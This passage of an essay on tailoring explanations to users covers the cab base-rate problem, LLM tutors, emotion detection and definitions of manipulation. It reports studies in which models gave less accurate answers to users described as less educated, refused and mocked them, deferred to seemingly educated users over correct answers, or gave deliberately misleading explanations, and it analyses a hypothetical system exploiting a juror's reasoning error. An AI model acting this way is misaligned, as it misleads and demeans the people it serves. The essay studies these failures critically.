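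The result also doesn't contradict Sleeman and colleagues. SMART used its model of the learner to select which weak elements to teach again and when to stop. The model didn't include the learner's false beliefs, and SMART didn't try to correct them.

Mastery learning, in which pupils study and take tests until they reach a set standard, can substantially raise achievement without a tutor. Benjamin Bloom claimed in 1984 that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, and the figure has shaped hopes for AI tutors ever since. It comes from two studies by his graduate students that combined tutoring with mastery learning. Mastery learning without a tutor raised scores by about 1.2 standard deviations, more than half of the combined effect.

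### Preparing for common mistakes

An explainer can also learn which mistakes people commonly make and design one explanation that prevents them. Psychologists found such an explanation for the cab problem in the 1990s. It uses natural frequencies, the kind of counts a person would get by watching cabs go by. For example, in a count of 100 cabs, 12 of the 29 reports of "blue" are correct.

This works partly because the counts include the base rate. Only 15 of the cabs are blue, so the number of correct "blue" reports is already small, and the juror doesn't have to remember to multiply by 0.15. The counts also make it hard to mistake the witness's 80% accuracy for the chance that the cab was blue, because the juror looks at the 29 reports of "blue" instead of the 15 blue cabs. But some counts leave out the base rate. If the explainer said that the witness correctly identifies 80 out of 100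 blue cabs and wrongly identifies 20 out of 100 green ones as blue, the juror would probably answer 80% again.

In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems with the same structure as the cab problem. Students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used probabilities in the standard form, and in 46% when they used natural frequencies. The experimenters didn't teach the students anything or find out what any of them had misunderstood.

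Later success rates were lower overall, but people still did better with natural frequencies. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 226 estimates from 35 articles, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that people solved, on average, about 4% of problems stated in probabilities and about 24% of those stated in natural frequencies.

A sixfold improvement is more than any of the diagnostic trials achieved, and it requires no user model. It relies on research into the mistakes people generally make, as a textbook's warnings do, rather than on predicting the mistakes of a particular juror.

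But about three people in four still got the wrong answer with natural frequencies. Diagnosis may be most useful for them, since the standard remedy has already failed. An explainer could show everyone the count of 100 cabs, ask what follows if the witness says "green", and look for an individual misunderstanding only if the answer is wrong. Most of the experiments measured whether people could solve the problem in front of them, and someone who divides 12 by 29 correctly may still answer 80% next week when the figures are given as percentages.

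### Teaching simulated students

Language models have made it easier to test methods that adapt to a student, because another model can play the student. In *Can Language Models Teach?* (2023), Swarnadeep Saha, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had one model explain questions to a weaker one under a limit on the number of explanations. The teacher therefore had to decide which questions were worth explaining. It looked at a few examples of how the student answered with and without explanations, and used them to estimate for each new question

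gain = P(correct answer with an explanation) − P(correct answer without one)

The teacher then explained the questions where it expected an explanation to most improve the student's chance of answering correctly. If an explanation would raise her chance from 90% to 95% on one question and from 30% to 70% on another, the teacher should explain the second. A third question, where she has a 10% chance either way, would be the worst use of the teacher's time, even though it is the hardest for her. Under this rule, a user model only needs enough information about the student to predict what an explanation will do.

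The same estimates can serve a hostile teacher. When the researchers had the teacher give misleading explanations, the student's performance got worse.

In *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024), Alexis Ross and Jacob Andreas studied how to choose examples for a student. Suppose one pupil adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, so that ½ + ⅓ becomes ⅖, while another adds them correctly but uses the same procedure to multiply. Worked examples of addition would help the first pupil but not the second, who can already add. Ross and Andreas built a method called AToM, which infers a student's current beliefs from her answers and picks the examples most likely to correct them. With simulated students, AToM did better than language models and standard methods from the theory of teaching.

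The study also tested teaching on people, which few researchers in this area had done. Both AToM and a language model taught people better than randomly chosen examples did. Random selection is a weak baseline, though. A comparison with carefully chosen examples that are the same for everyone, as in a good textbook, would better show the value of adapting to the individual.

### Trials of language-model tutors

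Recent trials with pupils have mostly compared whole systems. Rose Wang and colleagues tested Tutor CoPilot, a tool that suggests replies to human tutors while they teach, with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. In a 2025 trial with 165 pupils from five British secondary schools, Google and the education company Eedi compared human tutors with LearnLM, a language model whose messages expert tutors checked before pupils saw them. Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM were right 66.2% of the time on new problems from the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors alone.

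These results are encouraging for AI tutoring, but they can't show whether diagnosis helps, because LearnLM and the human tutors could both see a pupil's mistake and respond to it. LearnLM may have understood the pupils better, or it may have written clearer explanations or asked more questions.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, come closer to comparing different ways of responding to a mistake. They started from a three-step framework that Wang and colleagues had developed by interviewing expert tutors. The first step is to identify the pupil's error. Cho and colleagues suspected that experts can't fully describe what they do, so they also had GPT-4o read real tutoring conversations, with replies by both novices and experts, and write down the steps the experts seemed to follow.

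Two studies tested the experts' own framework and the steps that GPT-4o had extracted from conversations, using recorded mistakes by pupils in the first to fifth grades. In one study, GPT-4o wrote replies to the mistakes. In the other, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote them, after training with one of the two sets of guidance or none. In both studies, the steps GPT-4o had extracted led to better replies than the experts' framework did.

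"Better" here means that GPT-4o rated the replies higher for being useful, caring and human-sounding. As a check, eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies on the same criteria without knowing where the replies came from. The tutors agreed well with one another about overall quality, but less well about which replies sounded human. No pupils read the replies, so we don't know whether the higher-rated ones would have taught them more.

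Diagnosis may not have been what made the difference in the study. According to Cho and colleagues, the extracted steps mainly captured how experts communicate. In one of their examples, a pupil says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. Without any guidance, GPT-4o replied "I see where the confusion might have come from", then worked through the sum and gave the answer, 56. It never said what the confusion was, and the error isn't obvious, since adding before multiplying would give 66. Another reply doesn't diagnose the error either, but it asks the pupil to work out 6 × 9 and then add 2, which gives her something to do and may show where she goes wrong.

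To isolate the effect of diagnosis, researchers would have to give every pupil the same tutor, the same number of problems, and explanations of the same length and quality. Some pupils would get an explanation of their own mistake, some of a mistake another pupil had made on the same problem, and some of the most common mistake. A test a few weeks later, with new wording, would measure what they had learned. For the cab problem, researchers could show the comparison between the court's sample and the city's cabs to jurors who had misread the 80% and to jurors who had never heard of base rates. If both groups learned equally well from it, there would be little reason to find out which kind of juror the system was talking to.

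## Confusion, emotion and feeling stupid

A juror who answers 80% and then reads that the right figure is 41% will probably be confused, and she may also feel stupid. A test of what she has learned wouldn't measure either feeling, but both could affect whether she keeps thinking about the problem. Good teachers watch for such feelings and respond to them. An AI system could try to do the same, but this is worthwhile only if it can detect the feelings and respond helpfully.

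### When confusion helps people learn

In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2014) deliberately confused learners. The learners discussed descriptions of scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, and looked for flaws in the studies' design. Both characters gave correct opinions in some discussions, but in others they contradicted each other and the learner had to decide which opinion was better. The characters corrected every false statement by the end.

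Learners were reluctant to admit confusion, so the researchers also looked at how they answered questions right after each contradiction. The researchers ran two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, according to *I Feel Your Pain*, a later review by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues. Contradictions had no effect on learning unless they confused the learners. When they did, the learners learned substantially more than when the characters agreed, and were better at finding flaws in new studies, including some very different from the ones they had discussed.

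The researchers could randomize who heard a contradiction, but not who was confused by it. Learners have to pay attention and know a certain amount to notice that two opinions conflict, and such learners may learn more anyway. In *Confusion*, D'Mello and Graesser (2014) attribute the gains to the thinking people do to resolve their confusion, rather than to the confusion itself.

In a related experiment, a program told learners that some of their correct answers were wrong. These learners also learned more than those who got accurate feedback, but only if they reported being confused. An explainer that has to give its real reasons can't use false feedback or planted errors. It may not need them, because the juror's answer of 80% already conflicts with the true answer.

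A system that removes all confusion could therefore teach less. Suppose it shows the juror the count of 100 cabs before she has thought about the problem. She may follow every step without noticing that she would have reasoned differently, and then make her usual mistake on the next problem. D'Mello and Graesser cite a study of physics tutoring by Kurt VanLehn and colleagues, in which students rarely learned a concept unless they had first got stuck, regardless of what the tutor explained. In another study, observers recorded the emotions of 34 people using AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. Confusion was the only emotion that predicted how much they learned.

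Confusion seems to help only if people can resolve it. D'Mello and Graesser had people study how devices such as doorbells and toasters work, then figure out why one had broken down. They then watched videos of their own faces and rated how confused they had been at each moment. Participants who had partly resolved their confusion did better on a comprehension test than those who had stayed confused. In sessions with AutoTutor, confusion that people couldn't resolve tended to turn into frustration and then boredom.

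D'Mello and Graesser suggest a "zone of optimal confusion", in which the conflict is neither too small nor too large and the confusion is neither too short nor too long. They haven't measured these four limits, which probably depend on the person and the task, so a system can't yet use the theory to decide when to step in.

People can also learn more while being less confused. In an experiment that D'Mello and colleagues review, 93 people read the US Constitution and Bill of Rights. Some had to imagine they were checking the text for errors as part of a job application. This group reported less confusion and frustration than people who got no special instructions, and learned more. Reading a long document mainly requires staying interested. D'Mello and Graesser expect confusion to matter most when someone has to replace a faulty idea. Confusion may therefore be more useful to the juror who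 reads "80% reliable" backwards than to the one who has never heard of base rates.

### What to do when someone is confused

The help confused people ask for may not be what teaches them most. When Lehman (2014) surveyed learners for *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, they said they usually wanted more information when they were confused. She also found that expert human tutors most often respond to confusion with direct instruction. But in her two experiments, people learned when the program gave them a chance to stop and think about the concept.

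VanLehn and colleagues recommend a compromise. The tutor first asks the student to work out an answer, then asks her to explain it, and gives the solution only if she can't find one. For the juror, the system could ask how many of 100 cabs the witness would call blue and how many of those really are blue. If she got stuck, it would show her the 12 and the 17. The system has to notice that she is stuck, which it can tell from her answers, but it doesn't have to know how she feels.

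The approach suits someone who wants to learn, but a person who only wants to know whether to trust a decision about her loan has no reason to puzzle over it, and withholding the answer would annoy her.

### Tutors that respond to emotion

A second version of AutoTutor is designed to detect boredom, confusion and frustration from the conversation and the learner's posture and face. When it detects confusion, it tells her that some of the material can be confusing and encourages her to keep going. This puts the blame on the material instead of on her. Its animated face and synthetic voice express matching emotions.

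D'Mello and colleagues (2010), in *A Time for Emoting*, randomly assigned 84 learners to one of the two versions for two 30-minute sessions. In the first session, learners who already knew a lot about the subject learned less from the emotion-sensitive version than from the original. In the second, learners who knew little about the subject learned more from the emotion-sensitive version. Its results improved between sessions, while the original's stayed about the same.

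One plausible reason is that reassurance helps someone who is struggling but distracts or irritates someone who isn't, though the trial can't confirm this. In another experiment, *Tough Love*, an animated character responded to students with either positive or negative emotion, and the emotion influenced only students with little prior knowledge. These students may depend more on the character for signs of how they are doing.

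The AutoTutor trial also tested detection and sympathy together, so the same encouragement given at random moments might have worked equally well. Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman made a similar comparison with ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor. One version tried to detect uncertainty from a student's voice and words, and gave extra help when she was right but seemed unsure. Another gave it at random, and a third gave none. Among 72 learners, those who got help when they seemed unsure learned slightly more, but the difference wasn't significant. The program often failed to detect uncertainty, so this was a weak test of what better detection could do.

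Results for other systems are mixed. One animated companion mirrored children's expressions and posture and encouraged them to keep trying, but it had no significant effect on perseverance or frustration among 61 children. Characters in the learning game Crystal Island had some success responding to players' emotions, but not when players were confused. A tutor that told people to pay attention when their gaze wandered helped students of high academic ability most, the opposite of the pattern with AutoTutor. D'Mello and colleagues conclude from their review that such methods almost always work differently for different learners or tasks. A system that responds to emotion would therefore still need some information about what the person knows.

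### Three ways to make someone feel stupid

An explanation can be correct, clear and well timed and still leave someone feeling stupid, partly because answers often look obvious once we know them. In "A Scandal in Bohemia", Sherlock Holmes works out from scratches on Dr Watson's shoe that Watson has been out in the rain and has a careless servant. Watson says Holmes's reasons always make the answer seem "so ridiculously simple that I could easily do it myself", though each new deduction baffles him until Holmes explains it.

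Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those told how it had supposedly ended rated that result as more likely than those who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known. In the same way, the juror may look at the count of 100 cabs and wonder how she could have missed the answer. Since she has just said 80%, she can't tell herself that she knew it all along.

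Hindsight bias doesn't always lead to self-blame. In "The Red-Headed League", a client hears Holmes's reasons and decides they weren't clever after all, so Holmes loses standing. People also protect themselves from blame. Melvin Mark and Steven Mellor reported in 1991 that workers who had lost their jobs rated the layoffs as less foreseeable than other people did. It's plausible that good explanations make people feel stupid through hindsight bias, but these studies didn't test that.

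The remedy is to explain why the wrong answer is tempting. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that hindsight bias shrank when people considered how the opposite result could have happened. The system could tell the juror that 80% was the most common answer in Bar-Hillel's experiments, and that it would be correct for the sample of cabs in the court's test. Both statements are true, and the second explains her mistake if she misread the figure. Slovic and Fischhoff measured how likely people thought the results were, so it's a guess that this explanation would make the juror feel better.

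The level of detail in an explanation can also hurt, because it reveals what the explainer thinks of the listener. If the system starts by defining a percentage, the juror may conclude that it thinks she can't do simple arithmetic. Sandra Graham and George Barker studied a similar effect in 1990 by showing children films in which a teacher gave one pupil help he hadn't asked for. The children tended to think he was less able than a classmate who got no help.

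Tailoring may make this worse. Readers aren't insulted when a textbook defines a percentage, because they all get the same definition. But if the juror knows that a system adapts to its users, she may take a simple explanation as an insult.

The system could avoid this by giving a short answer first and offering more detail. Lehman's survey suggests that people welcome information when they are confused, so the same paragraph might be helpful to someone who asked for it and patronising to someone who didn't. But people who don't realise they have misunderstood won't ask, so the system could also ask everyone the same question, such as what follows if the witness says "green". Nobody can take that as a judgment of her in particular. The evidence for offering detail on request is indirect, because neither study compared requested with unrequested detail.

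Third, correcting someone can threaten her standing, even if she accepts the correction. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, many polite phrases protect the listener's "face", her wish to be respected and to act freely. Telling her "You ignored the base rate" threatens her face more than asking "Shall we count what happens with 100 cabs?"

In *The Politeness Effect* (2008), Ning Wang and colleagues tested whether a tutor's politeness affects how much students learn, using students who were learning an industrial engineering program. A person behind the scenes chose the tutor's comments, which were either polite or direct. Students with the polite tutor learned more. The benefit was greater for those who preferred indirect feedback, had less experience with computers or had no background in engineering.

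The effect has been harder to find in classrooms. In a 2011 study of 132 high-school students, Bruce McLaren, Krista DeLeeuw and Richard Mayer compared polite and direct versions of a chemistry tutor. The polite version didn't lead to significantly better test results. Students with little prior knowledge tended to do better with the polite tutor, while those with more tended to do better with the direct one. This pattern resembles the AutoTutor result but was only a tendency.

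A system can be polite with little effort and almost no model of the user, so politeness seems a sensible default. But the user may not recognize a very gentle correction as a correction. If the system only says that 80% is an interesting way to look at it, it is being sycophantic rather than polite, and the juror may leave with the same wrong answer.

### When the user model causes the harm

A language model told that a user has less education may give less accurate answers, not just simpler explanations. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found this drop in accuracy in some models in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before multiple-choice questions and compared the models' answers with those given without a biography. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA,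 which targets common misconceptions.

The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions each model got right in one experiment. Poole-Dayan and colleagues kept the hobbies and other details the same within each pair of biographies, so that only the level of education differed.

| Description of the user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
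| Highly educated, from the US | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Highly educated, from Iran | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Less educated, from the US | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Less educated, from Iran | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian but by less than one point for the highly educated one. On TruthfulQA, it fell from 78% to 66% for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's scores hardly changed in this experiment, although they dropped by two or three points on SciQ in another one with less educated users. Llama did worse on SciQ with every biography, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Much of its decline therefore can't be due to assumptions about education. The extra text may have distracted a small model.

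Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. When the user was described as a Russian villager, Claude declined to say which bombs release a much larger share of their energy as heat than conventional bombs do, and suggested talking about fishing. It correctly answered "nuclear bombs" when it had no information about the user.

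Some of the strangest replies may have another cause, because Claude seems to have treated the biography as a character to play rather than a description of the person asking. It answered a question about eggs in a rural accent, saying its own schooling hadn't covered such words, and responded to a question about investing by saying that people in its village didn't worry about money. The biographies also invited stereotypes. One described "Jimmy", from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'". Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such caricatures may have exaggerated the results.

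Role-play can't account for every refusal, though. Claude told some users that a question was too technical for someone with their life experience, which is a judgment about the user. It answered the same questions correctly for other people. Similarly, after Chen and colleagues made their chatbot treat the user as poor, it denied that there were direct flights to Hawaii. A system may reasonably use a guess about someone's education to choose its words, but not to change the facts it gives them.

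Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes. Models may have learned human prejudices about people with little schooling or imperfect English. Companies also train models on human ratings of the models' answers, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could learn from these ratings to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. The study didn't test either explanation.

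People rarely describe their background to a chatbot, but many chatbots now remember facts about their users between conversations. Kabbara told MIT News that accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers of English. The least educated users may also be the least able to spot a wrong answer.

### Tests on newer models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the newest models in it date from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the test of stated education on 2026's leading models. Claude 3 Opus is several generations old, so its 26-point drop is a poor estimate of how current systems behave.

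The closest recent evidence is about how people write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) distinguishes bias in response to an explicit user profile from bias in response to the user's language. The distinction is useful because removing a user's education from a stored profile won't stop a model from inferring it from her spelling or grammar.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open-weight models on 190,911 versions of real requests for help with writing, which varied in how fluent their English was. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did copy weaknesses in vocabulary and style. The overall quality of the answers differed substantially between the most and least fluent requests. A user who wants help because her English is poor may therefore get an answer in poorer English than a fluent user would. This is a disadvantage, but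 a different one from a model giving false information to users who seem uneducated.

An earlier study, *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), did measure factual accuracy. On a broad test of knowledge, models were 7 to 20 points less accurate in Singaporean or African American English on questions they had answered correctly in standard American English. Selecting those questions exaggerates the effect, because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses and almost any rewording would lose a few. But average accuracy also fell on the full set of questions.

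Being treated as educated can cause problems too. The forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* reports that a Llama model gives up correct answers more readily when the user seems educated. A commenter pointed out that the users gave no argument and that the model didn't check its working again. Listening more carefully to an expert might be sensible, but the model deferred without finding out whether the users knew better. An educated juror who insisted on 80% might be worse off with this model than one who seemed uneducated.

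Developers can check for both problems by asking the system the same question with different descriptions of the user. The wording and level of detail may vary, but the facts should stay the same. If the answer changes from 41% to 80% when the user's schooling changes, the system has failed the check, even if it words the answer kindly.

### Asking a machine instead of a person

Despite these problems, people may feel less stupid asking a machine than asking a person. In 1988, Stuart Karabenick and John Knapp gave students a difficult task and offered them help from either a computer or a research assistant. Far more students asked for help when it came from the computer.

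In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had participants talk about themselves to an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed a person was controlling it, and others believed it was fully automatic. Those who thought it was automatic reported less fear of disclosing personal information and showed more sadness. The interviewer looked the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether participants believed a person was listening.

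This is an important advantage for explanation, because a patient who would never tell her doctor that she doesn't know what "chronic" means may ask a chatbot. It also weakens one objection to having a system explain its reasons plainly and let people ask questions, which is that some people are reluctant to ask for help.

But the advantage may depend on users believing that the machine isn't judging them. Some users of Chen and colleagues' dashboard were uncomfortable with the chatbot's guesses about them, and seeing an estimate of their intelligence or anxiety would probably be worse. Hiding the estimate would spare users' feelings but prevent them from correcting it. A system that doesn't form lasting estimates of such traits avoids this choice.

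### Guessing how someone feels

To respond to someone's feelings during a chat, a system usually has to infer them from text. In 2020, Dorottya Demszky and colleagues published GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, and trained the language model BERT to recognise them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, BERT averaged 0.46 across the categories, with 0.86 for gratitude but only 0.37 for confusion. Confusion may be harder to detect because people may not say they are confused, or even know it, whereas grateful people tend to say thank you.

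Newer models are far more capable than BERT, but these tests have another weakness. The labels in GoEmotions came from readers, who had to guess what the writers felt. Jiayi Li and colleagues compared such guesses with the writers' own reports in *Can Third Parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025). Both human readers and language models often got the writers' emotions wrong, though the models generally did better. A system could therefore match a human reader and still misjudge what the juror feels.

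Even if a system correctly labels a user's emotion, it may not be able to work out how to respond. D'Mello and colleagues give the example of boredom, which can come from thinking that a task is pointless or from finding it too hard or too easy. Bored students, like the four jurors who all answer 80%, can therefore need different help. D'Mello and colleagues cite a study in which researchers told students with low ability in maths how relevant the subject was to their lives. The students valued maths less afterwards, apparently because they found the message threatening.

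A system could ask about lasting traits instead of guessing at passing moods. Chambers (2023), in *User-specific explanations of AI systems attuned to psychological profiles*, designed a scheme that uses neuroticism, extroversion and anxiety about AI to choose an explanation. It adds up points as follows:

- A bad outcome counts +3 and a good one −3.
- An important decision counts +1 and an unimportant one −1.
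- High neuroticism counts +2 and low neuroticism −2.
- High extroversion counts −2 and low extroversion +2.
- High anxiety about AI counts +1 and low anxiety −1.

Users in the middle of the range on a trait get no points for it. Users with a total of −4 or less get no explanation. Those who score above −4 and up to −1 get a picture, those who score up to 3 get a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the decision, and those who score above 3 get an explanation in ordinary language.

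Suppose a bank's AI system refuses two people a loan that is important to both. One is neurotic, introverted and anxious about AI, so her total is 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9, and she gets an explanation in words. The other is calm, extroverted and unworried by AI, so her total is 3 + 1 − 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, and she gets a picture. Both may want to know exactly why the bank refused them, and both have the same reason to contest a mistake. The scheme gives them different amounts of information because of their personalities, regardless of what either has misunderstood.

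Chambers also classifies people by comparing them with the other participants. Someone counts as neurotic if her score is more than half a standard deviation above the group's average, so she could get a different explanation in a calmer group. The three questionnaires contain 31 questions, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants to know about her loan. The user study tested whether the scheme chose the explanations people preferred, but people can prefer an explanation they understand less well.

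### The law on emotion recognition

Some of these systems would now be illegal in schools in the European Union. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The article that sets out the ban doesn't specify a type of data, but elsewhere the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as data from someone's face, voice or way of moving.

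In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that apply this definition to the ban. Under these guidelines, the ban covers a system that infers emotions from how someone types, but not one that infers them from what the person writes. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban covers.

If the Commission is right, a school could use a chatbot that infers from a pupil's messages that she is frustrated, but not the emotion-sensitive AutoTutor, which also tracks her face and posture. ITSPOKE's analysis of students' voices would probably be illegal too. The law would therefore allow the kind of emotion recognition that is harder for pupils to notice, since a pupil would see a camera but may not realise that a chatbot is inferring her mood from her words.

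It's less clear whether the ban covers confusion. The Act's preamble gives embarrassment and shame as examples of emotions but doesn't mention confusion, and D'Mello and Graesser note that researchers disagree about whether confusion is an emotion. The Commission wants "emotion" interpreted broadly, so a school that uses cameras to detect pupils' confusion would be unwise to assume the ban doesn't apply.

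## When tailoring an explanation becomes manipulation

A chatbot that can tell when a pupil is frustrated could use that knowledge to help her or to sell her something. It could use a model of her reasoning errors in the same two ways. To ban the harmful use and keep the helpful one, lawmakers and developers need a definition of manipulation that separates them, but existing definitions conflict.

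### Three uses of one error model

Suppose a system's error model predicts that a juror will overlook the base rate. The system could prevent the error by presenting the evidence as counts out of 100 cabs, so that she can work out the 41% for herself.

The AI could also add evidence to offset the user's error. It could give her the usual percentages, then mention that a month of traffic-camera records from the same street also shows 85% of the cabs are green. The right answer is still 41%, because the records only confirm a figure she already had, but that figure is now harder to overlook.

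The system could also rely on the error to convince her. Suppose the police found paint on the victim's coat that is 20 times as likely to be there if the cab was blue. The witness alone puts the odds of a blue cab at 12 to 17, so the paint raises them to about 14 to 1, or 93%. Paint analysis is tedious to explain, so the system leaves it out. It tells her only that the witness said "blue" and is right 80% of the time, because the error model predicts that she will then conclude that the cab was blue. Everything it tells her is true, and her conclusion is very probably true, but the evidence she has supports only a 41% probability that the cab was blue.

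### Definitions of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by examining their own decision. Threats don't count because the victim knows about them, whereas people who discover they were manipulated tend to feel played.

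Susser and colleagues apply this to nudges, which steer people's choices without taking any options away. They don't think nutrition labels are manipulative, because the labels are in plain view and help people decide more carefully. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and uses a bias. The count of 100 cabs is like the nutrition label. The camera records are less clear, since the juror doesn't know why the system mentioned them, but she can see them and decide what they are worth, which she can't do with the paint.

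Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, don't settle on a single definition. They describe four features that a definition could include:

- Incentive: influencing the person would increase the system's reward during training.
- Intent: the system's behaviour makes sense as the result of planning how to achieve some goal. This doesn't require the system to have a mind.
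- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: on one definition they discuss, the person would have been better off overall without the influence.

Incentive, intent and covertness don't distinguish the helpful uses of the error model from the harmful one. If developers reward a system when jurors reach the right answer, it has an incentive to change their beliefs, and it may plan to do so by presenting counts without explaining why it uses them. Some researchers would classify all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning. The remaining criterion is harm, and people disagree about which changes to someone's beliefs are harmful.

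El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define a message as manipulative if it is likely to influence someone by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade her decision-making. The definition doesn't mention intent or secrecy. They call the damage to her decision-making a process harm and any bad result an outcome harm. Honest argument can still cause outcome harm, for example if it persuades someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child who turns out to be allergic to it.

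El-Sayed and colleagues put personalisation in their lowest category of risk, although they warn that it can make other techniques, such as frightening an anxious person, more effective. They also think a speaker may have a responsibility to fit rational arguments to the listener. In their view, arguing in technical terms that the listener can't understand isn't rational persuasion and comes closer to manipulation. A system that gave the juror only Bayes' theorem in symbols, leaving her to take its word for the answer, could therefore fail their standard by tailoring too little.

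None of these researchers discusses the cab problem, so the table applies their accounts to it. The last row adds a case with no paint, in which the system tries to make the juror blame a blue cab by mentioning only the witness.

| What the system does | Susser and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues | El-Sayed and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shows the counts | Not manipulation, because it corrects the error | Not manipulation, unless all planned influence counts | Rational persuasion |
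| Adds the camera records | Probably not, because she can weigh them | Probably not, because there is no clear harm | Rational persuasion |
| Leaves out the paint (true conclusion) | Manipulation | Depends on what counts as harm | Manipulation |
| Mentions only the witness (unsupported conclusion) | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

### When the conclusion is true

The accounts disagree most clearly about the paint. The juror ends up with the right belief about the cab, so a definition of manipulation that requires her to be worse off might not apply. Carroll and colleagues mention another view, that bypassing someone's deliberation is itself a harm, and on that view the definition would apply.

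But the juror may be worse off than she seems. If a lawyer points out the base rate, she may lower her estimate to 41% and give up a true belief, because she has never heard of the paint. If the system is wrong about the paint, neither she nor the lawyer can notice the mistake. Nothing has corrected her own error either, so she will probably make it again in a case where there is no paint.

Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to people's autonomy, their ability to make their own choices for their own reasons. They accept that a greater benefit can justify manipulation, as it might in the cafeteria. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so researchers would have to show by experiment that a given technology reduces autonomy. If the reply is right, leaving out the paint could manipulate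 the juror without reducing her autonomy, and critics of the omission would need to object to something else, such as the poor reasons it leaves her with.

The definitions also disagree about exploitation that is accidental or open. If a system hits on a misleading phrase by chance, Susser and colleagues wouldn't call this manipulation, because they require intent, but El-Sayed and colleagues could. If a system announces that it is about to appeal to the juror's gut feeling and succeeds anyway, the influence isn't hidden, but it may still exploit a bias. Carroll and colleagues give the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which give smokers no new information but don't seem clearly manipulative.

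More recently, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defined AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from her. The juror knows that the system wants to convince her that the cab was blue, so this definition might not cover a system that doesn't mention the paint. It is a much better fit for a shopping assistant that secretly earns a commission.

### Would she accept it if she knew?

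NAG's short argument for Professor H would have been awkward to explain to him, which suggests that tailoring is acceptable if the person would still accept it after learning about it. This rule needs to specify whether the person must accept the conclusion or the method. If the system told the juror about the paint and admitted why it had left the paint out, she would still conclude that the cab was blue, and with better reason, but she would probably object to the method. A rule that only required her to accept the conclusion would therefore permit exploitation whenever the conclusion was true and the system had good evidence it hadn't used.

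The rule gives sensible results when applied to the method in all three cases. The counts and the camera records would work just as well if the system said why it had chosen them. But the system couldn't tell her it was relying on her to misread the witness's 80%, because she would then stop misreading it.

The rule can still exclude harmless tailoring. An anxious juror might benefit from a slower explanation but become more anxious if the system told her why it had slowed down. Someone else might find the counts helpful but resent the system's prediction that she would need them.

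Testing whether people would approve of an influence once they heard about it can also permit manipulation. Many people would probably approve of the cafeteria's layout, and someone who enjoys flattery might approve of being flattered. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users whether they approve of a change in themselves after it has happened, but by then the system has already changed the people answering. The company that asks may also profit from a particular answer.

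Systems also rarely ask users how they would react to the tailoring. A system that applies the rule without telling the juror has to predict her reaction from its user model, so a mistake in the model can lead it to approve its own tailoring. Telling her what it did would avoid this, and for the counts it would take one sentence.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

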